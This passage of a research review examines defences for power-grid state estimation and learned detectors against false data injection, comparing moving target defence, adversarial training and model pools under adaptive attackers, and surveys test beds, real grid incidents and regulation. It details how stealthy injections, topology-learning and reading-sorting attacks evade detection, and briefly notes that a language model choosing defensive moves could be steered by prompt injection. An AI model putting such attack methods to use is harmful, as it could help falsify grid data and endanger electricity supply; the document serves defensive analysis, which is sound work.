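The first two detectors learned from labelled attacks and could use other features when the address became unreliable. The other two learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything else, so random addresses made ordinary traffic look unusual to them. An operator using detectors of the second kind would have to retrain them or remove the address from their inputs before turning on this defence.

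The 95% shows that the forest tolerates a shift in one field, which is useful when equipment is replaced or renumbered, but it does not measure resistance to an attacker. When Sánchez Collado attacked the detectors with gradient-based changes while the addresses were random, the forest's accuracy was 13% and the linear model's was 0%. The thesis nevertheless presents the defence as a significant gain in robustness, though it also recommends adding adversarial training and robust anomaly detection.

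### Forecasters

No published study seems to have tested MTD on a demand, wind or price forecaster. In their 2024 survey, Lakshminarayana and colleagues listed image classification as the only application of rotating models, and the 2026 task force report by Zografopoulos and colleagues discusses rotating models only for attack detectors. That report recommends other protections for price forecasts, such as flagging inputs when prices fall far outside the predicted range.

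Physical MTD does little to protect a forecaster, because changing line reactances does not make a falsified temperature inconsistent with other data. A pool of models could still help. Because forecasts are numbers, the operator would take their median instead of a majority vote, and an attacker would have to shift at least half of the models to move it far. However, all the models would learn from much the same weather and demand records, so they might share weaknesses, as the student detectors do. Many utilities probably retrain their forecasters from time to time anyway, which is a weak form of rotation. A simple first experiment would be to measure how well an attack designed for last month's forecaster works on this month's.

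## Experiments in which the attacker adapts

Most simulations so far have tested a defence against an attacker who did not know about it or knew only an earlier version. A utility cannot assume that real attackers will know so little, because researchers publish their designs and intruders can study a system for a long time. Lakshminarayana and colleagues note that the people who attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 had spent months gathering details of its operation.

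### What an adaptive test requires

Image researchers adopted adaptive tests before grid researchers did. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a checklist for evaluating defences that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. According to the checklist, evaluators should design attacks for the specific defence, use several kinds of attack, and check that each search has run until it stops improving. AutoAttack, the fixed set of attacks behind the RobustBench scores, covers the second and third points. It combines two gradient searches, a search for the nearest class boundary, and a search that needs no gradients. Its settings are the same for every model, so it may miss a weakness specific to one defence.

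*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) adds that evaluators who test at a single size limit can mistake a failed attack for robustness. They can check for this in grid detectors by raising the limit until the attacker is able to cancel the injection. Recall should then fall to about the false alarm rate. If it stays at 90%, the attack search is failing.

The table sets out what an adaptive attacker should have in a test of each defence.

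| Defence | Attacker's knowledge | What the test should include |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The final weights | Kinds and sizes of attack that were absent from training |
| Model pool | Every current model, or the recipe for making them | Attacks on the pool's average output, scored on a fresh pool if the operator rotates models |
| Physical MTD | The layout, the location of the devices and the schedule | Fresh readings after every move |
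| Event-triggered MTD | All of the above, and the detector that raises the alarm | Attacks designed to avoid the alarm and the move that follows it |

### Pools and rotation outside the grid

A pool is much weaker against an attacker who has all its models. For example, three linear detectors with weights (3, −1), (1, 2) and (1.5, 1.5) vote on whether to raise an alarm. A positive score is a vote for an alarm, and each detector gives a falsified input a score of 1.0. The attacker may change each of the input's two values by up to 0.4.

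| Attack aimed at | Change | Three scores | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first detector | (−0.4, +0.4) | −0.6, 1.4, 1.0 | Alarm |
| The average of all three | (−0.4, −0.4) | 0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | No alarm |

In the 2025 tests by Chen and colleagues, the attacker had access only to the base detector, a setting closer to the first row of the table. The closest evidence on attackers with better information comes from work on malware detection and images.

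Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, ran what they describe as the first study of several moving target defences in malware detection. Attackers evaded the defences at high rates on both Android and Windows, by using examples that transferred from other models and by repeatedly querying the live detector. They could also discover important settings of the defence by probing it. The transfer attacks are directly relevant to grid pools, whose members descend from one base detector. The query attacks may matter less, because an intruder who falsifies meter readings may not see whether the control room received an alarm.

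More recent work shows that adaptive tests can also be flawed. One image defence combines a network's answers on several resolutions of the same picture, and a 2024 attack reportedly reduced its robustness almost to zero. According to *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), that attack changed pixels by up to 160 steps on the 255-step scale, 20 times the usual limit of 8. Attacks within the limit still exposed some weakness, but much less than the 2024 result suggested. Many of the successful changes also altered what people saw in the picture. Grid experiments need the same check on the size of changes, especially where the search does not limit it, as in the 2025 comparison of detectors.

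A fair test of rotation would let the attacker build pools using the published procedure, design attacks against them, and then try those attacks on a new pool built the same way. If recall stayed high, replacing the models would give protection, whereas low recall would mean that successive pools share their weaknesses. None of the grid experiments described so far tests rotation this way.

### Learning the grid from its readings

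Liu, Ning and Reiter acknowledged in 2011 that an attacker would struggle to obtain the measurement matrix H. *Topology Learning Aided False Data Injection Attack without Prior Topology Information* (Higgins, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed in simulation that an attacker can estimate the grid model from meter readings alone. The simulated attacker did not know which buses were connected or the properties of any line, but could read every meter and alter some or all of them. The simulation used the full nonlinear equations on the IEEE 14-bus system, with artificial load profiles.

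The attacker needed at least 200 sets of readings. Higgins and colleagues estimated that an intruder collecting one set a minute would be ready after three to four hours, which they considered negligible compared with the time it takes to break in. The attacker could also check whether the estimate was good enough. Without that check, the residual exceeded the alarm threshold in about 20% of the attacks. When the attacker held back any attack that failed it, the residual stayed below the threshold. An attacker who had learned only one region well could still attack that region.

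This makes the timing of moves critical. An operator who changes reactances every hour leaves such an attacker 60 sets of readings per setting, short of the 200 needed. An attacker who reads the raw telemetry every ten seconds can collect 200 sets in 33 minutes, but learns less from readings taken so close together, because they are similar. Lakshminarayana and Yau had assumed that an attacker needs at least 500 sets. The 2021 experiment used a grid that did not change and left changing networks to later work.

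### An attacker who sorts the readings

An earlier paper, *Stealthy MTD Against Unsupervised Learning-based Blind FDI Attacks in Power Systems* (Higgins, Teng and Parisini, 2020), tested a learning attacker on a changing grid. It simulated operators who changed one line at a time, either by switching it out of service or by altering its reactance by 10%. Several grid settings recurred in random order. The attacker knew nothing about the grid and built false data injections from past readings.

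These moves worked well against an attacker who treated all past readings alike. Switching a single line exposed every attack, and changing a single line's reactance exposed over 95%. The researchers then let the attacker group the readings by grid setting and use only the group that matched the current setting. Detection fell below 3% for switching with 16 settings in use, and below 10% for reactance changes. The attacker did not need to know which group was the normal one.

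The triangle grid from the earlier sections shows why this is possible. Raising x12 from 0.1 to 0.12 changes every flow by about 0.03, three times the meter error of 0.01, so at constant demand the readings fall into two distinct groups. If demand varied by 10%, f13 could move by 0.08, and the groups would overlap.

The main simulations assumed that loads varied by only about 0.1%, which favours the attacker. When Higgins and colleagues increased the variation, the operator caught more attacks. The attacker could offset this by comparing only readings taken under similar loads. On the 14-bus system, sorting readings into about 25 load groups cut the effective variation from 10% to below 1%. Grouping takes far more data, although an intruder with months of access might have it. It was also less reliable under the full nonlinear equations, where the attacker needed more readings.

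### Attackers who notice the move

An intruder who cannot relearn the grid quickly may still notice that it has changed. Lakshminarayana and colleagues warn that such an attacker may then check the grid's parameters before injecting anything. The hidden moves described earlier are meant to prevent this. Xu and colleagues explain that the attacker then keeps building injections on outdated knowledge.

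The table shows how much detection the operator gives up for this on the triangle when customers draw 0.2 at bus 2 and 1.1 at bus 3. Both moves raise x12 to 0.12. The last column gives the length of the smallest injection, in the most exposed direction, that raises an alarm 95% of the time when meter errors are 0.01.

| Second change | Residual the attacker sees in genuine readings | Operator's residual, false shift at bus 2 | Operator's residual, false shift at bus 3 | Smallest injection caught 95% of the time |
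|---|---|---|---|---|
| x13 to 0.08 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.26 |
| x13 to 0.1125 (hidden) | 0 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.57 |

Anyone who checks can easily detect the first move. The second is invisible but lets through injections about twice as large. A hidden move may not exist on a real grid. The 2020 paper notes that finding settings that keep all the flows constant can take a lot of computation or be impossible within the grid's limits.

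An attacker can also prepare for a move without detecting it. *Stealth Attacks Against Moving Target Defense for Smart Grid* (2024) assumes an attacker who knows the old matrix and cannot observe the change. It defines an attack as resilient to MTD if the attack still passes the bad data detector and corrupts the estimated state after the move. If line 1–2 is the only line on the triangle with a D-FACTS device, a false shift at bus 3 alone is resilient. Frequent moves do not help against such an attack, because it depends on where the devices are, which the operator cannot easily change.

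### A watermark in the line reactances

In 2020, Higgins and colleagues proposed hiding the operator's reactance changes in the meter noise. The operator makes small random changes, about 1%, generated from a secret seed. This is called physical watermarking, because the operator knows the pattern and can check whether the readings follow it. The readings no longer fall into groups, so the attacker can't sort them.

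A 1% change is also too small for the bad data detector to expose an attack from a single set of readings. The operator therefore adds up the residuals over time:

S = (r₁ − T) + (r₂ − T) + … + (r_k − T)

Here r₁ to r_k are the latest k residuals and T is their normal average. Without an attack, the terms mostly cancel. If an attack raises the average residual by d, the sum grows by about d with each reading, while its random part grows only with the square root of k. A small error therefore becomes detectable if it lasts long enough. If d is half as large, detection takes about four times as many readings.

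Detection of the sorting attacker approached 100% on both the 14-bus and 118-bus systems as more lines carried the watermark, when the sum covered ten readings. In one example, the alarm came after four readings. That attack tried to shift angles by 20 degrees, about seven times the typical shift in Chen and colleagues' hardest test, so a subtler attack would go undetected for longer. An intruder who needs only a few minutes of false readings could finish before the alarm. The paper also reports an error rate of about 3% over 1,000 readings. It calls these type II errors, which normally means missed attacks. The figure fits false alarms better, since an alarm limit two standard deviations above normal would produce a false alarm rate of about 2.3%.

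The attacker in this test adapted to ordinary reactance changes. The researchers designed the watermark afterwards and did not develop a new attacker to defeat it, so the detection rate near 100% does not come from a fully adaptive test.

### Varied plans from a diffusion model

Xiao and Weng generate several plans for each situation with the diffusion model described earlier, to avoid repeating the same settings whenever demand is similar.

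They tested it on the IEEE 118-bus and 300-bus systems with the full nonlinear equations. About 20% of the lines had D-FACTS devices, which could change reactance by up to 50%. For each of 1,000 combinations of load and line reactance, they ran the optimisation of Lakshminarayana and Yau from random starting points and kept 100 distinct plans. They trained the model on 700 of these combinations and tested it on the other 300. The table shows the share of attacks that the bad data detector caught, the rise in generation cost, and the computing time per plan.

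| Method | Caught, 118 buses | Cost per hour | Time | Caught, 300 buses | Cost per hour | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation of Lakshminarayana and Yau | 95.7% | $5,300 | 19.5 s | 94.1% | $18,600 | 96.4 s |
| Xu's robust design | 93.8% | $8,900 | 16.7 s | 92.4% | $29,700 | 81.7 s |
| Optimisation with a statistical distance | 93.2% | $15,700 | 8.4 s | 90.8% | $45,200 | 38.6 s |
| Optimisation with a learned cost model | 94.4% | $12,900 | 0.78 s | 91.6% | $37,900 | 1.86 s |
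| Reinforcement learning | 88.3% | $7,600 | 0.12 s | 84.6% | $23,400 | 0.29 s |
| Variational autoencoder, another generative model | 78.1% | $10,200 | 0.25 s | 74.9% | $30,800 | 0.64 s |
| Diffusion model | 98.5% | $1,700 | 0.59 s | 97.3% | $5,400 | 1.43 s |

The attackers in this table do not adapt, because they build every injection from the grid model as it was before the move. The injections are large, shifting the voltages by at least a tenth of their normal range, and the detector has a high false alarm rate of 5%. About 6% of the diffusion model's plans on the 118-bus system had no valid power flow, compared with 2% for the original optimisation, so an operator would have to check each plan before using it.

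Surprisingly, the diffusion model beats the optimisation whose plans it learned from. Xiao and Weng credit the many starting points and a training weight that favours good plans. The weight can explain little of the improvement, because a plan with the diffusion model's average score gets only about 5% more weight than one with the optimisation's average score. Without the weight, the model still caught 98.1% of attacks on the 118-bus system. Running the optimisation five times and keeping the best plan would show how much of the improvement comes from having more attempts.

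The variety of plans is useful in operation. When about 20% of the devices were unavailable, at least one of the model's five plans was still usable in about 80% of cases, compared with roughly 25% for the single plan from the optimisation.

Xiao and Weng also tested an attacker who collected readings from a series of deployed plans while demand varied by 2%, then trained a neural network on them to produce readings that would look normal. The detection rate fell for every method as the attacker collected more data. It fell fastest for the original optimisation and stayed highest when the operator chose at random among the diffusion model's plans. The paper plots these rates without giving their values, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

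This attacker adapts only in part. Its network learns from all the settings mixed together, much like the weaker attacker in the 2020 study, which failed until the researchers let it sort the readings. Xiao and Weng leave attackers that recognise recurring settings to future work. They also do not give the attacker a copy of the diffusion model, which would produce a list of likely plans.

An operator who reuses settings can delay a patient attacker roughly in proportion to the number of settings. As a rough example, suppose the attacker can tell the settings apart and needs 200 readings from each, at one a minute. If the operator rotates among five settings, the attacker has enough data on all of them after about 17 hours. With 100 settings, it takes about two weeks.

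### ROAM: changing which sensor is which

*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) changes the data instead of the grid. Phasor measurement units send their readings to a concentrator, a computer that aligns them in time and forwards them to the control centre. ROAM swaps the identity labels of some sensors at the concentrator, and the control centre restores them. An intruder who alters the reading labelled as sensor 7 may be altering sensor 12's reading, so the falsified set no longer fits the grid model. Swapping labels adds nothing to generation cost.

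The control centre can restore the labels by using a secret seed shared with the concentrator, which is fast, or by predicting each sensor's reading and matching the arriving values to the predictions, which is slower but needs no secret. A reinforcement learning agent decides every few seconds what share of the sensors to relabel, which ones, and how many to restore by each method.

The main measure is the share of stealthy attacks, calculated by multiplying the share of falsified readings that reach their intended sensor by the share that the detector misses. The table shows this share on the 14-bus system for fixed relabelling levels, before the agent takes over. The hybrid uses the seed to restore 60% of the relabelled sensors.

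| Sensors relabelled | Seed, secret | Seed, compromised | Prediction | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 30.6% | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| 20% | 12.7% | 46.2% | 15.7% | 11.6% |
| 100% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Time to restore at 100% | 1.5 ms | 6.1 ms | 90.9 ms | 18.0 ms |

A stolen seed can make the defence worse than having no defence. At 20% relabelling, the control centre restores the labels wrongly and assigns some falsified readings to the sensors the attacker intended. The hybrid should limit this damage to the sensors that depend on the seed, but Haider and colleagues have not yet measured it with a compromised seed.

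The first row also shows that the test attacks were not perfectly stealthy, because the detector flagged 69% of the falsified sensors without any relabelling. A perfectly stealthy injection, of the form Hc, would leave the residual unchanged.

For the adaptive test, the researchers trained a second agent as the attacker. It sees the grid's state, the share of sensors relabelled and the split between the two restoration methods, but not which sensors have moved. They first trained it against a fixed defender, then trained the defender against it, then trained the attacker again. The table compares this attacker with the fixed attacks for the main version of ROAM. The error is the relative difference between the restored and true readings at the attacker's targets.

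| Test system | Stealthy, fixed attacks | Stealthy, learned attacker | Error, fixed attacks | Error, learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 2.2% | 2.6% | 14.6% | 38.2% |
| 57 buses | 2.9% | 1.8% | 31.9% | 57.8% |
| 118 buses | 1.7% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 20.6% |

The paper's main result is that the share of stealthy attacks stayed below 2.6% with the learned attacker. But on the two larger systems, the learned attacker was less stealthy than the fixed attacks, so by this measure it was not a harder test. Its reward gave more weight to damage than to avoiding detection, and the damage rose on every system. The paper gives the largest increase as 2.6 times, but its figures for the 118-bus system show a fourfold rise.

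The attacker adapts because the researchers retrained it against the updated defender, but its capabilities are limited. On the 118-bus system, it must choose 983 numbers at every step, and its first round of training lasted only 10,000 steps. It also starts without a grid model to keep its changes consistent with the physics.

Haider and colleagues rule out an intruder who works out the new labels within one reading interval (17 to 33 milliseconds). But the labels in their hardware test changed only every three seconds. The control centre's own matching takes about 91 milliseconds on the 14-bus system, so an intruder with similar tools might have time to work out the labels and use them. An adaptive test should include that attacker. It should also include one who falsifies readings before they reach the concentrator, because the false values would apparently keep their correct labels.

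The hardware test ran the trained agent on a real-time simulator of the 118-bus system, with 18 virtual measurement units and one physical one. The defence neutralised 290 of 342 attacked sets of readings, or 85%. The detection rate reached 83% by the end of the session, compared with 93% in simulation. The control centre processed readings under the new labels 78 milliseconds after each relabelling on average, and 383 milliseconds at worst. The test used a coordinated injection attack at several units and did not include the learned attacker.

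## Test beds, operating grids and recorded attacks

Few studies of either defence have come closer to a real grid than the hardware test of ROAM, which included one physical measurement unit. According to Zografopoulos and colleagues, detectors tested with real devices attached to a simulator carry over to practice far more reliably than those validated only in idealised grid models, which often fail when exposed to real protection logic, noise and delays.

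### A microgrid with a digital twin

A digital twin is a model that runs alongside a system and predicts how it would respond to a change. Rath, Sahoo and Sengupta (2023), in *Digital Twins for Moving Target Defense Validation in AC Microgrids*, used one to check each move of a moving target defence before the microgrid carried it out. Their microgrid has four generators and no link to the main grid, so its own controllers must hold the frequency and voltage steady. Changing line reactances has less effect in such a network because its lines have more resistance relative to their reactance, so the defence instead changes the controllers' gains, which set how strongly each generator reacts to a deviation.

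At each step, the defence adds a small pseudo-random number to the current gain. After 100 steps, a gain has typically moved about ten times the size of one change from its starting value. The twin predicts the effect of each new value and the defence applies only acceptable ones, which keeps the gains from drifting to unstable values.

If an attack gets through, another part of the defence responds. Each controller compares its neighbours' measurements with its own:

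e = Σ a (x_neighbour − x_own)²

Here a is the weight the controller gives each neighbour. When e exceeds a threshold, the controller sets the weight of the suspicious signals to zero and uses the twin's predictions instead.

Rath and colleagues simulated an intruder who began falsifying signals from all four generators after three seconds. Without the defence, the generators stopped sharing the load properly and their frequencies drifted. With the defence, e spiked immediately, the controllers discarded the false signals, and the microgrid kept running normally.

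The experiment ran entirely in software, and its results are plots for one attack, with no detection rate. The twin, a small neural network, was trained on data from the same simulated microgrid, so it probably predicted better than it would for real equipment. The check also compares the generators only with one another, so an intruder who shifted all four measurements by the same amount would leave e at zero. The simulated intruder did not do this, since e spiked.

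### A language model that chooses the moves

In *An LLM-guided Moving Target Defense Framework For Virtual Power Plants*, Chen, Yan and colleagues used a large language model to choose defensive changes to a virtual power plant's communication network. The model takes a description of the intruder's behaviour and selects actions from an approved list. Fixed rules then reject any action that would interrupt the plant for too long, and an optimisation sets how often to repeat the remaining actions.

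The optimisation balances two costs. A long interval t between moves gives an intruder more time, and a short one interrupts the plant more often. For a unit of priority w, an interruption of d seconds per move and a total defence period T, the best interval works out as

t = √(dT / w)

A unit with four times the priority therefore moves twice as often.

The researchers simulated a 123-bus distribution feeder with 28 energy resources and emulated its communication network. The network controller was real software, but the test included no physical energy devices. An intruder scanned the network to prepare for a denial-of-service attack, and the language model recommended three actions. The table gives the intervals while the plant was supporting the grid's voltage.

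| Action | Stated interruption per move | Interval, most critical units | Interval, least critical units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnect a unit's switch elsewhere | 0.1 s | 0.8 s | 1.82 s |
| Randomise the communication path | 0.15 s | 1.0 s | 2.2 s |
| Replace the access keys | 0.2 s | 1.83 s | 4.06 s |

By the formula, an interruption twice as long should lengthen the interval by a factor of 1.4, but the keys' interval is more than twice the switches' interval. The keys' interval would fit an interruption of about 0.5 seconds, so one of the published figures is probably wrong. Even with the published figures, the moves would interrupt a critical unit about 38% of the time if they did not overlap.

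Voltage normally recovered within two seconds of a sudden rise in load. An attack on four of the seven distribution switches cut off 16 units and prevented recovery. With the defence running, recovery took five seconds if the attack failed and longer if the intruder briefly got through.

The experiment does not show what the language model contributes, because the researchers did not compare the model with a simple rule that applies every approved action. The model also introduces a weakness. Zografopoulos and colleagues warn that attackers can manipulate language models through prompt injection, which hides instructions in the text a model reads. The approved list limits the harm, because an injected instruction could at most make the model choose a poor action from the list.

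### What detectors can see in recorded traffic

*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* includes a test on recorded traffic from real and virtual substations. The messages use IEC 104, a protocol that lets control centres read meters and send commands. The researchers cut the recordings into 7,107 two-minute windows, 637 of them from attacks, and trained a detector on message headers and timing but not the values inside the messages. The paper's adversarial training results appear in an earlier section.

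| Attack | Windows | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking reports | 65 | 0.98 |
| Replaying old messages | 105 | 0.87 |
| Altering messages in transit | 207 | 0.35 |
| Posing as a legitimate device | 148 | 0.32 |
| Changing reported values | 112 | 0.11 |

The detector did well on attacks that disturbed the flow of messages but badly on those that changed only the messages' content. It also raised about six false alarms per eight-hour shift, and the researchers do not claim that a control room would accept this rate.

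They then simulated the 14-bus system to find out which data reveal which attack. They set every detector to a false alarm rate of about 5%.

| Data available | Disturbed messages | Careless change of values | Stealthy injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network features | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Residuals from state estimation | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Recall of 0.06 on stealthy injections is no better than the false alarm rate. The researchers conclude that no better model could detect these injections, because the inputs lack the necessary information. That holds for the inputs in the table, which leave out the meter readings. The same researchers' random forest, which did use the readings, had a macro-F1 of 0.97 before any evasion attempts. Adversarial training cannot help a detector whose inputs contain no information about the attack, but physical MTD can, because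 an injection designed for the old grid leaves a residual once the grid has changed.

Attackers who knew only part of the grid model injected large but inconsistent changes, and were easier to detect than attackers who crudely altered one line's reading. Against an estimator that used the full nonlinear equations, an injection designed on the linear model went undetected only when the attacker knew between half and all of the grid's layout. These results support the reasoning behind MTD, though the researchers did not test MTD itself.

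The last experiment followed a stealthy injection over time, with that nonlinear estimator. The attacker could move one angle by 4 degrees without raising the residual. The researchers tried two tests on the estimated angles. A trend test predicts the next value and raises an alarm when its accumulated errors grow too large. A pattern test learns which combinations of angles and voltages occur in normal operation and measures how far the estimate lies outside them. The table gives the share of 50 attacks that each test caught, at a target false alarm rate of 5%.

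| Shift per step | Trend, 14 buses | Pattern, 14 buses | Trend, 118 buses | Pattern, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05° | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.02° | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The trend test adapts to a slow attack and stops detecting it. The pattern test responds to the accumulated shift, but it missed half of the slowest attacks on the larger grid. Those runs lasted 40 steps, so the shift never exceeded 0.8 degrees, and the test might have caught more attacks in longer runs. The researchers estimate that on average 88% of a shift at a single bus must fall outside the normal pattern, but an attacker who coordinates several buses could stay closer to that pattern.

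None of this work combines real traffic with a real grid. The recorded attacks had no grid layout, the 14-bus and 118-bus systems used simulated loads and communications, and the IEC 104 recordings did not include the grid's physics. The researchers say the next step is a test bed that combines all three.

### Where operators have installed reactance devices

Physical MTD requires devices that change a line's reactance, and some grids already have them. The manufacturer Smart Wires says its equipment is installed on more than 40 transmission circuits worldwide. Its current product, SmartValve, changes the power flow without altering the line itself. Idaho National Laboratory's *Distributed Flexible AC Transmission Systems (D-FACTS), Advanced Power Flow Control* explains that each module injects a voltage a quarter of a cycle out of step with the current, which affects the flow as a higher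 or lower reactance would.

The equivalent reactance is the injected voltage divided by the current. A fixed 1,000 volts acts like 1 ohm on a line that carries 1,000 amperes, and like 2 ohms when the current falls to 500. The MTD studies assume that reactance stays constant until the next move. An operator would need the device to hold its reactance constant, or would have to update H as the current changed.

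Operators bought these devices to carry more power on existing lines. National Grid's *Working smarter to get to net zero* describes installing 48 SmartValves on five circuits at three British substations to shift power from overloaded lines to underused ones. National Grid put the gain at 1.5 gigawatts, and Smart Wires (2024) reports that an expansion in 2022 and 2023 added another 0.5 gigawatts. In New York State, the utility Central Hudson installed 15 of the devices on a 345-kilovolt circuit in 2023 and gained 185 megawatts, according to Industrial News' *Advanced power flow control is unlocking utility value in the Americas*. Modern Power Systems lists further projects in Colombia and Australia, and one set of devices that was moved from Greece to Bulgaria.

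These devices are fast enough to use for security. NS Energy describes operators adjusting reactance in real time, and Lakshminarayana and colleagues consider a change every few hours sufficient. However, no operator appears to have said publicly that it adjusts these devices to expose false data. In 2024, Lakshminarayana and colleagues called moving target defence a likely candidate for future adoption.

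The number of devices is a bigger obstacle. Each changed line makes old injections detectable in at most one new direction. Changing five circuits on a grid with 300 buses would therefore leave them undetectable in at least 294 of 299 directions. The simulations described earlier assumed devices on a much larger share of the lines. A device that is relieving congestion also can't be adjusted for another purpose without cost.

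The new settings may also be hard to keep secret. National Grid connects its devices to the control centre through SCADA, the same telemetry system that carries the meter readings, so an intruder with access to SCADA might read the settings as the operator applies them.

### Learned models in control rooms

Little has been published about machine learning in control rooms. ERCOT currently uses it for a forecasting tool and a monitor of market prices. Neither detects stealthy injections, the task on which researchers have tested both defences most. No operator appears to have stated publicly that it uses adversarially trained models or rotates a pool of models. Some may use these defences without announcing it, and a vendor may harden a product without telling its customers how.

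Language models may come into use sooner than learned detectors. Zografopoulos and colleagues expect them to explain forecasts and retrieve procedures for electricity market analysts in the near term, with people still making the decisions. The mathematics of adversarial training in this report covers meter readings and weather data, where a limit on the size of a change has a clear meaning, but such a limit has no obvious meaning for a page of text.

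### How intruders have attacked grids

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. A US government alert from February 2016, based on accounts from the companies' staff, reported that the intruders had obtained legitimate credentials and entered through remote-access connections. They opened circuit breakers with the companies' own control software or with remote administration tools, then wiped computers and corrupted the firmware of devices that linked substations to the control centre. Staff restored supply within hours by switching equipment manually.

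In 2016, malware now known as Industroyer cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. It automatically sent commands to breakers in several protocols that substations use, including IEC 104. How the intruders first got in is less certain than in the 2015 attack.

Accounts of the most recent large case, in Poland, conflict. Zografopoulos and colleagues associate a wave of cyberattacks in 2025 with an outage that affected about half a million people. Poland's national computer emergency team, which investigated the attacks of 29 December 2025, described damage to control equipment at wind and solar farms but no loss of electricity supply. In that account, the half million are customers of a heating plant that the intruders also attacked, and their heating stayed on. The team's account is probably more reliable because the investigators were closer to the evidence. The team also found internet-facing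 devices without multi-factor authentication and equipment that still had default passwords.

The incidents of late 2026 mostly affected office systems and websites. *Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado* (Topping, 2026) reports that an intrusion disrupted a rural cooperative's billing and telephones, and that a ransomware group claimed to have stolen data. *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how pro-Russian hackers replaced the home page of the city's electricity distributor while residents were using the site to follow outages caused by Russian strikes. *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities* (Industrial Cyber Brief, 2026) repeats a November press report that a cyberattack caused the blackouts, without confirmation of the cause.

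| Incident | Way in | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Stolen credentials and remote access | Opened breakers, wiped computers | Outage of several hours |
| Kyiv, 2016 | Uncertain | Malware sent breaker commands | Outage of about an hour |
| Poland, 2025 | Exposed devices, default passwords | Damaged control equipment | Supply continued, by the investigators' account |
| Colorado, 2026 | Undisclosed | Claimed theft of data | Billing and telephones disrupted |
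| Kyiv, 2026 | Undisclosed | Replaced a web page | Website offline |

One current campaign comes closer to the control of equipment. In the alarmist newsletter *Time To Get Prepared?*, Snyder relays a warning that five US agencies issued on 19 August 2026 about attacks on Siemens industrial controllers with AI-written scripts. Snyder also quotes an account of Iran-affiliated hackers who have broken into internet-exposed controllers in energy and other sectors since at least April, in some cases altering the data on operators' displays. The false data was aimed at human operators rather than machine learning models, and the account mentions no widespread outages.

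Explosives and missiles did far more damage in the same weeks. On 20 November 2026, Russia struck a 750-kilovolt substation in western Ukraine during an attack that left parts of Kyiv and ten regions without power, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia targets Europe's largest substation in mass energy attack on Ukraine*. Four days later, three departments in south-west Colombia lost power after what the presidency called a terrorist attack, according to The Rio Times' *Colombia Blames Attack for Southern Blackout* (2026). The local utility recorded the simultaneous loss of two circuits between the same two substations.

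The Colombian case shows a gap in the training of the learned controllers described earlier. The N−1 rule prepares a grid for the loss of one line, and the contest's opponent also cut one line at a time. Training against that opponent does not expose a controller to the loss of two circuits at once on a grid already weakened by earlier attacks.

### No recorded adversarial examples

There appears to be no public record of anyone using an adversarial example against a learned model in an operating grid. There is also no confirmed public case of a stealthy injection against state estimation, although Liu, Ning and Reiter first described how to build one in a 2009 conference paper. Intruders have falsified readings in other systems, as when the Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, replayed recorded normal readings to hide its sabotage of Iranian centrifuges.

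One explanation is that intruders have not needed such attacks. In 2015, they could open breakers directly, so deceiving the state estimator would have meant more work for little extra effect. Operators also use few learned models, which leaves intruders few to target. If utilities close off the easier ways in and give learned models more authority, intruders will have more reason to deceive those models.

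The other explanation is that such attacks have happened and nobody noticed. A successful adversarial example raises no alarm, and investigators can reconstruct logins and breaker commands more readily than a classifier's mistake. Utilities also publish little, and Kyiv's distributor has not disclosed the technical details of the attack on its website. If investigators had a 5% chance of recognising and publishing each such attack, all three of three attacks would go unreported 86% of the time. The lack of recorded attacks is therefore good evidence against frequent, damaging attacks of this kind, but weak evidence against a few quiet ones. It also means that nobody can yet measure how either defence performs against a real intruder.

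### What official bodies recommend

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies from six other countries published principles for AI in operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to understand the risks of AI, decide whether a particular use justifies them, test and govern the models, keep people in charge, and make sure systems can fail safely. They assume that a model will sometimes be wrong, so their advice applies whichever defence a utility chooses.

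In its 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology identifies adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the three kinds of mitigation that have held up best against adversarial examples. Moving target defence is not among them. The institute also warns that the three methods reduce accuracy and require more computation.

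By contrast, Zografopoulos and colleagues of the IEEE task force argue that hardening a model once is generally insufficient for long-term protection. This disagreement is smaller than it looks because the institute writes about machine learning in general, where there is no physical grid to alter, and because the task force's assessment, as noted at the start, is not independent.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their outputs, with measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data where appropriate. It prescribes no method, so either adversarial training or moving target defence could form part of compliance. High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of electricity. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law in force since July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in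 this category, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

The duty probably does not cover detectors of false data, which are the main subject of this research, because the Act's recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity from the definition of a safety component. A learned controller that keeps lines from overloading is more likely to be covered.

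### Conventional security first

The recorded attacks are a strong reason to put ordinary security measures in place before either defence. In Ukraine in 2015, multi-factor authentication would have made the stolen credentials much less useful. Segmentation, which limits traffic between office and control networks, would have put more barriers between the first infected computer and the breakers. Manual switching restored the power. An adversarially trained detector would have had no falsified readings to detect, and changing line reactances does not stop a valid command to open a breaker. Studies of physical MTD also assume an intruder who stays outside the control centre, but the 2015 intruders were operating its software.

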